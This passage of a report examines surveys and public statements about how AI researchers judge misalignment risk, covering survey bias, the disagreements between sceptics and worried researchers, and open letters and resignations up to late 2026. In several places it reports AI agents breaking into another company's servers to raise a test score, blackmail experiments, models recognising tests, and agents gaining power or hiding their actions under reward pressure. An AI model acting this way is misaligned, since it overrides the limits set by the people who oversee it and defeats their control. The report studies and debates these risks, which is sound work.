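To reduce bias from who chose to respond, AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the survey's content before they agreed to take part. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so committed campaigners can't have made up most of the sample. These checks are reassuring, but they can't detect whether respondents held different opinions from nonrespondents of the same age, country and seniority.

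If researchers who want more safety research were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 72% in the 2024 round would correspond to 56% of the people invited, which is still a majority. They would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to reply for that share to fall to half.

The trends differ much more in how easily a change in who replied could explain them. To produce the whole rise from 49% to 68% without any change of opinion, researchers who wanted more safety research would have had to become more than twice as willing to reply, relative to everyone else, between 2016 and 2022. The overall response rate fell from 21% to 17% over those years, so if both groups had replied at the same rate in 2016, the rate among those who wanted more safety research would have had to rise to about 24% while everyone else's fell to about 11%. This is hard to believe, since people learned little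 about the survey's content before they agreed to take part. But between 2023 and 2024, when the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, an increase of only about a fifth in the relative willingness of worried researchers to reply could account for the whole change in the extinction answers. The earlier rise is therefore solid evidence of growing concern, and the later one is weak evidence.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

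### Do the questions lead people towards alarm?

Critics in *Scientific American* argued in January 2024 that the survey was biased towards an alarmist view and exaggerated the danger. One reason for suspicion is that the 2022 and 2023 rounds were funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers and the full list of questions, so others can redo the analysis.

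The wording of the questions is more open to criticism. The question about long-run effects gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, and respondents judge Russell's problem right after reading his argument for it. People who had not been thinking about extinction may feel they should give it a probability above zero because the question mentions it. When a team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main worry in their own words, only 3% mentioned existential risk.

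Some critics also complained that few people had answered the extinction questions. In 2022, 149 respondents answered the general version and 162 answered the one about loss of control. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who finished the survey gave two estimates, one on a version of the extinction question and one on "extremely bad" outcomes. The four wordings produced similar results in 2023, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

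This answers the complaint about numbers, but only partly answers the complaint about leading questions. All four wordings mention extinction. If mentioning it raises people's estimates, all four results would be too high even though they agree with one another.

Grace and colleagues themselves cite evidence that such estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, different ways of asking changed college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. People gave much lower figures when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers are used to working with numbers, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher estimates. But people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to think about one, which weakens the second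 point.

### Seventy years between two versions of the same event

In AI Impacts' own data, wording has its most striking effect on estimates of timing. Some respondents estimate when HLMI, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, will be feasible. Others estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. These are the years by which respondents as a whole saw an even chance of each.

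| Survey round | Machines outperform people at every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and for the automation of all jobs was 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. Before the question about all jobs, respondents estimated dates for four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and thought of a job that would be among the last to go. This may have reminded them of obstacles they wouldn't think of when asked about "every task". Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which might also have led them to give earlier dates for HLMI.

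Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. In 2023, people who estimated when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave an average answer of 17 years. When people estimated the probability for given years, their answers implied an average of 34 years.

These dates also require more processing than the other results. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then average the curves. Tom Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The answers about safety research and extinction don't depend on such curves.

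These effects make any single forecast doubtful, including the 2042 date and the 10% risk estimate. They matter less for comparisons over time, because a wording that distorts the answers in one round will probably distort them similarly in the next. Between 2022 and 2024, the expected date moved closer on both versions of the question, by 18 years for tasks and 66 for jobs. This is good evidence that researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner.

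Earlier arrival dates can raise concern even if people think the danger is no greater. A researcher who believes alignment needs 30 years of work could be relaxed about machines expected in 2060 but alarmed if the same machines were expected in 2042.

### Answers that are now two years old

The December 2024 answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents had not seen the 2025 experiments on blackmail and narrow training or the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Many had probably never used an agent that could work for hours without supervision. No later round has yet measured how these developments affected researchers' views.

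Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a newer but small poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

Respondents to the Cybernews poll put the likelihood of catastrophe no higher than those in AI Impacts' last round did. Support for slowing down looks stronger than the 34% AI Impacts found in December 2024, but AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole, while Cybernews asked only about the most powerful models. Cybernews had 103 respondents, so each of its figures has a margin of error of up to ten points. The poll also took place a few weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned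 with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.

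## How does misalignment rank among researchers' worries, and why do they disagree?

AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers about misalignment, so they don't show how often researchers would raise it themselves. The University College London (UCL) survey is better evidence on that, because it asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Few mentioned misalignment or extinction.

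### An open question

The UCL team emailed a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,260 completed questionnaires from June and July 2024, of which 3,718 included an answer to the open question.

One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer by hand to up to three of them. For example, a fear that fake videos would put actors out of work could count under both misinformation and jobs. Because of this overlap, the shares for all the categories add up to about 137%. Some of the shares are listed below.

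| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Too little human oversight of decisions | 1.9% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Alignment and control shared ninth place with privacy, regulation and poor performance, while existential risk came sixteenth. These ranks depend on how finely the team divided the categories. Adding "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and unspecified fears about safety to the two categories most closely related to misalignment gives at most 12% of answers, more than malicious use alone received. But worries about how people use AI can be grouped too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these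 worries were still about twice as common as worries about what AI might do by itself.

The categories were also hard to separate. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding of responses, writes that few respondents who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant. One answer about a tool "misused in the wrong hands" was classified as misuse, although it could equally describe malicious use.

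Respondents' main worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that it is, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Researchers therefore disagree about misalignment partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

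AI Impacts criticises UCL's survey because only about 4% of the people invited ended up in the analysis, compared with 15% in AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, and because UCL left out about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only questionnaires on which the respondent had ticked a consent box. UCL also offered no payment, so people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) adds that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey also came two years before agents attacked Hugging Face.

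### Naming one worry and giving another a 10% chance

About half of AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This doesn't contradict the UCL result. A researcher might think that AI is 90% likely to worsen online fraud, 60% likely to destroy many jobs and 10% likely to escape human control. If asked for one worry, she might well name fraud, because it's almost certain and has already affected her family, but still take the 10% risk seriously.

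A researcher can give such an estimate without opposing AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

The two answers are still hard to reconcile if the 10% is taken literally. If half of it is the chance of extinction, the expected toll in a world of eight billion people is 400 million deaths, which should trouble a researcher more than fraud does. The explanation may simply be that most people don't worry in proportion to expected harm. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests instead that most machine-learning researchers have no actual belief behind such a number and give one only because they are asked for it in a survey.

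AI Impacts accepts that the figures are rough guesses. They are good evidence that many researchers won't rule out a catastrophe, but weak evidence that those researchers worry about it much. The UCL answers show what researchers do worry about, without showing how likely they think the other dangers are.

### A panel of risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, including misalignment, discrimination and harm to the environment. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between, so they can learn from each other without deferring to the most famous expert. This study ran three rounds with 272 experts from September to November 2025.

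For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy, which is a much lower threshold than extinction. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, then assuming sensible, cost-effective measures.

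The experts estimated that misalignment had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years without new measures, and a 9% chance with them. Yet misalignment was not among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts gave false information only a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe.

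False information could rank higher because Saeri and colleagues ordered the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm (3) and a 30% chance of severe harm (4), which averages 3.3 with no chance of catastrophe. Another expert might give a different risk a 50% chance of minor harm (2), a 25% chance of substantial harm and a 25% chance of catastrophe (5), which averages only 3.0. A risk that will probably do little harm but could be catastrophic therefore ranks low.

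The categories also overlapped. "Dangerous capabilities", which had the highest chance of catastrophe at 21.5%, covered abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the harm came from criminals, a misaligned system or an accident. That figure probably includes some concern about misalignment.

Discrimination also ranked outside the top five, with an estimated 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if sensible measures were taken. The scale was a poor fit for discrimination, because unfair decisions usually harm many people a little. One expert described formulas that overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked what those deaths should be compared with, since the alternative might be a more expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover.

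All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most. If they had all picked three and spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8%, concentration of power 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance 22.1%. Misalignment and discrimination were again outside the top five. Like UCL's much broader group, this panel, which included many people who study AI catastrophes, worried more about what people will do with AI than about misalignment.

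The probabilities deserve less trust than the ranking. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, even if sensible measures were taken. That included exposure to toxic content, which is hard to believe. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a good record do, and that worried people may have been more willing to join. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the panel included policymakers and risk managers from financial firms, so it doesn't represent machine-learning researchers. The ranking also has a weakness, because between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and those who study a danger may overrate it.

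### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field asked how much they agreed with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns.

People with the "controllable tool" view thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

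| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

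Field's summary rounds the top figure to 78%. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. An engineer can likewise believe that bridges rarely collapse and that bridge designers should worry about collapse. The top figure therefore doesn't show near-agreement that the danger is great. The two views are also tendencies, and many people hold a mixture of them.

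Field also asked respondents how well they knew some terms from safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the name for Russell's point that almost any goal gives a system reason to survive and gather resources. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well.

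That figure is low for an idea so central to the case for concern, but people can know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so many of them must have met the idea elsewhere or worked it out themselves. Experts also have gaps in their own field, and 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard term for training a model by reducing its average error on examples.

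### Does study cause concern, or concern cause study?

Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, researchers who read more of it would become more concerned.

The opposite explanation is at least as plausible. People who already fear AI read about the danger, and some take jobs in safety, where they learn the vocabulary. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship that also funded his study. He surveyed only about ten safety researchers, but because only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, a few safety researchers could account for much of the gap. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks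 overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

In a small experiment within his survey, Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random: a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, one of two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary news article about AI. The respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly change more minds than the news article. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and five minutes of reading teaches much less than a course would.

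Interviews from 2022 also suggest that ignorance is not the main reason researchers disagree. Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for AI risk to 97 AI researchers, who were divided over whether the arguments were valid even after hearing them. Common objections were that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of making AI useful, and that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release. Field built his nine statements from the objections in 42 of the interviews.

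In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents as a whole. Lack of study evidently doesn't make most researchers dismiss the danger. Study and concern probably reinforce each other, but measuring how much each increases the other would require an experiment in which randomly chosen researchers take a full course and answer the same questions a year later.

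### Will AI systems act on goals of their own?

Yann LeCun, who signed the 2015 open letter, is the best-known sceptic. Field cites a 2023 post in which he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. LeCun has argued that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, so a machine will have it only if someone builds it in. He also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. He expects the systems that reach that level to have a different design, with limits on their behaviour built in from the start. He left Meta in late 2025 to develop such systems.

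Russell's argument doesn't need a wish to dominate, because instrumental convergence applies to ordinary tasks too. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice and urges people to work on the problem, sets out objections in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. A good answer to Russell is that capable people have goals too, and most don't try to seize power. Another objection is that AI might have goals without seeking power to achieve them. But conscience, the law and other people of similar strength restrain most humans, and it isn't clear what would restrain a system more capable than everyone around it.

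The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakened part of the sceptics' case. Agents running on language models broke into another company's servers in pursuit of a test score, although nobody had built in a desire to do so. This is the pattern Russell described, but the attack supports a narrower claim than his because the agents showed little sign of wanting lasting power.

### Can people correct mistakes in time?

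Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case against fears of catastrophic misalignment in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which transformed the economy, but only over decades, because factories had to be rebuilt and workers retrained. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to find and fix faults.

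Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a system has to perform well on smaller tasks before an organisation gives it power over anything important. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the clips, its owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They also point out that safety doesn't depend on alignment alone. A company can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and require a person's approval, just as a bank protects itself against dishonest staff without making every employee honest.

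This argument is strong for faults that show up early, but a system that behaves well only during tests would pass every stage, and models can often tell when they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge deception but regard it as an engineering problem. The history of simpler systems is also less reassuring than their account suggests. The health-care algorithm passed its industry's tests because those tests used the same faulty proxy, and the Dutch tax authority used its fraud model for six years before the public learned of it.

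Speed also matters. If an insurer checks a sample of decisions once a month, a human assessor who handles 20 claims a day will make about 400 decisions before anyone notices a fault. An agent that handles 1,000 a day, weekends included, will make 30,000. The insurer could check the agent every day instead, so the outcome depends on whether organisations increase their checks as fast as they delegate more decisions.

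Both sides can find support in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its usual monitoring would have caught the attack early, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but was not running on those tests. Because the attack came from a test inside the company, the gradual testing that customers demand offered no protection. The case for normal technology is more convincing as an account of how people could control AI than as a forecast that they will.

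### Machines, or the people who own them?

Other sceptics accept that AI could do enormous harm but expect the harm to come from people and firms. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another expected catastrophe to come from slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than from a rogue machine. Some respondents to the UCL survey blamed concentrated power, the pursuit of profit or the behaviour of large technology companies.

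This view has the important advantage that its evidence doesn't depend on predictions about future AI. Criminals already use AI for fraud and a few companies already own the most powerful models, and alignment would not solve either problem.

Concern about corporate greed is a good reason to work on other dangers, but a weaker reason to dismiss misalignment, because a company in a hurry is also more likely to release a system it doesn't understand. The Delphi panel rated competition among the most severe risks partly for this reason. A developer that slows down to make its system safer loses business to its competitors, while everyone shares the benefit. A researcher who blames corporate greed and one who fears misaligned agents could therefore support the same rules on testing before release.

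### What counts as evidence?

Field borrows a distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches from Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The distinction helps explain why the argument has been so hard to settle. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems, or from small problems that seem likely to grow. Those who take the philosophical approach ask what a far more capable system would do, and are willing to reason from imaginary cases unlike any current system.

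The philosophical approach can look like guesswork to an engineer. Several of Field's respondents complained that a text predicting AGI had simply extended a line on a graph. Philosophers can answer that waiting for evidence from real systems is unsafe if the first clear case could do irreversible harm. The Delphi experts also disagreed more about dangers that have no historical record, including misalignment, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

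The teams that run the surveys also disagree about whether to ask researchers for the probability of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question treats researchers as experts on the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that governments have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that each decision rests on some guess about what will happen. That is a fair reason to ask, though it doesn't make the answers accurate.

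Experiments on agents have given the two approaches more common ground than they had when the example was an imaginary cleaning robot. A hospital can measure how often an agent breaks the rules when handling old referrals, how many of those breaches its staff catch, and whether the next model does better, even though it can't measure the chance that AI will one day escape human control.

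## What have researchers said in public, and how much should it count?

Surveys reach researchers who might never have raised misalignment themselves, while open letters and resignations come only from people who decided to speak. But since 2023 those people have included pioneers of the field and the heads of the companies that build the most powerful systems.

### A six-month pause and a single sentence

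In March 2023, signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They were concerned about both misuse and misalignment, fearing that machines would spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs and eventually escape human control. They wanted laboratories to spend the pause agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would oversee. Yoshua Bengio signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter has collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

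The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models. The four objected publicly within days. They argued that AI was already doing harm because of choices companies had made, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the world with synthetic text and images. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from those choices. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

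They were right that the harms were real and that particular companies were responsible. But this doesn't show that a future loss of control is unlikely. Requiring developers to disclose how they build their systems would help people investigate both problems.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed at first, according to Gulf News' *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders warn*. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had not signed the pause letter, but the new statement was easier for them to sign because it didn't ask their companies to do anything.

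The sentence doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. One signatory might fear a machine with the wrong goal, while another might fear a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, mentioned both malicious use and the threat from future AI systems themselves in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later argued that many smaller disruptions could add up to a catastrophe, also signed. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone takes extinction seriously, but weak evidence that they expect misalignment to cause it.

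### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. He told interviewers that he had once expected machines smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He had assumed that the brain learned better than artificial neural networks did, but the newest language models stored far more facts than any person knew, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

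Hinton was also struck by how easily digital systems share what they learn. If a thousand copies of a model each read a different book and then combine the resulting changes to their weights, every copy learns from all thousand books. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking or writing. Hinton worried about misuse, including disinformation and weapons. Like Russell, he also worried that a system smarter than people would seek more control.

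Bengio had signed the 2015 letter, so the argument about misaligned machines wasn't new to him. He had thought human-level AI was decades away, perhaps a century, but in 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to think it would probably take 5 to 20 years. He also wrote that researchers find it psychologically hard to accept that their life's work might be harmful, and that concern for his children and grandson helped him face the question.

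Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's changes of mind are better evidence than a signature from someone who has worried about AI for twenty years, because both men had good reasons to prefer their earlier view. But they mainly changed their estimate of when powerful AI would arrive, and neither had made a new discovery about how hard alignment is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same progress and remained a sceptic.

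### Longer statements, more precise claims

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. They discussed misuse, such as automated warfare and mass surveillance, as well as misalignment. On misalignment, they wrote that nobody yet knew how to make an AI system reliably follow complex values, and that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Co-authoring a paper like this means agreeing to much more than signing a single sentence does, so it reveals more about what a researcher believes.

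In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The introduction mentioned lost jobs and freedoms, national security and extinction, so its concerns went beyond misalignment. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right, and the total later passed 134,000. Because anyone could sign, the total is evidence of public support but not much evidence of what researchers think.

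The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, was more cautious. It discussed misuse and loss of control separately, and judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. It also found that models could increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Experts disagreed widely, it reported, about the chance of losing control. With over 100 contributors, the report is a better guide to what experts could agree on than any of the letters, but its evidence ends in December 2025.

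### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government only to help develop the tools for a global slowdown, although the Los Angeles Times described the statement as a call for the slowdown itself. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many signatories, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they didn't want a pause.

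The open letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026). An early count on the blog thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, used LinkedIn staff numbers to estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

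These percentages don't measure agreement among researchers, because the staff totals include lawyers and salespeople, and some of the signatories aren't researchers either. The copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous.

The wording was also vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "address emerging risks" could refer to agents that break into another company's servers or to machines that replace humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let more people sign. He is probably right about its effect, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

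Some signatories gave their reasons in comments. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Micah Carroll of OpenAI was concerned about both misuse and misalignment. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan.

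### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic after three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that both companies were gambling with people's lives. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), whose reporter complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

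Coxon's accusations were narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but didn't call it fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the race would lead companies to cut corners. He gave no probability of extinction. Infostart's *Egy lemondás, amely megrázhatja az MI-piacot* (2026) reports his view that, in the most aggressive scenarios, people could lose control by the end of 2027.

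Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's safety researchers supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to worry more. He gave no figures, though a company could easily check this with an anonymous poll.

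Nautilus quotes a much gloomier forecast from Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and served as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He put the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone at about 50%.

The most detailed argument came from Paul Christiano, who had led the early work on learning from human preferences and had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, sets out his reasoning:

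1. AI systems may soon do all the research needed to improve AI. Each generation would then build a better one, and six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade.
2. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores. This can favour agents that gain power, hide what they do and weaken human control, because all of these can help an agent score well.
3. Faster progress makes alignment harder and a failure more damaging, while leaving less time to correct mistakes.

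Christiano concluded that there was a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control in the very near term. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die as a result. He is also unsure how soon AI will be able to automate AI research. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* gives his range as several months to several years.

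Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano had long expected progress to be gradual and manageable. Like Hinton and Bengio, he had changed his mind mostly about the speed of progress, but he also cited real incidents of agents misbehaving, which didn't exist in 2023.

### Executives call for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among AI's risks,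 but his reasons for slowing down were mainly about losing control of AI.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

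Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous ones. This is a reasonable objection to the pause letter's timing, but the signatories also wanted time to set up regulators and outside audits, which didn't require more capable models.

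Later that month, the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters report on them under the title *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind called his estimate of the extinction risk "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded". Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said its teams had become more isolated from one another and its direction had become harder to influence. Ceron Uribe also spoke of everyone losing their jobs, a concern separate from misalignment.

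Irving, who took part in the project, thought the executives' proposals were too weak. In his view, a company doing something very dangerous should slow down on its own, and the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement. Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deny people its benefits. In that November essay, he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on AI's ability to improve itself. He still believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

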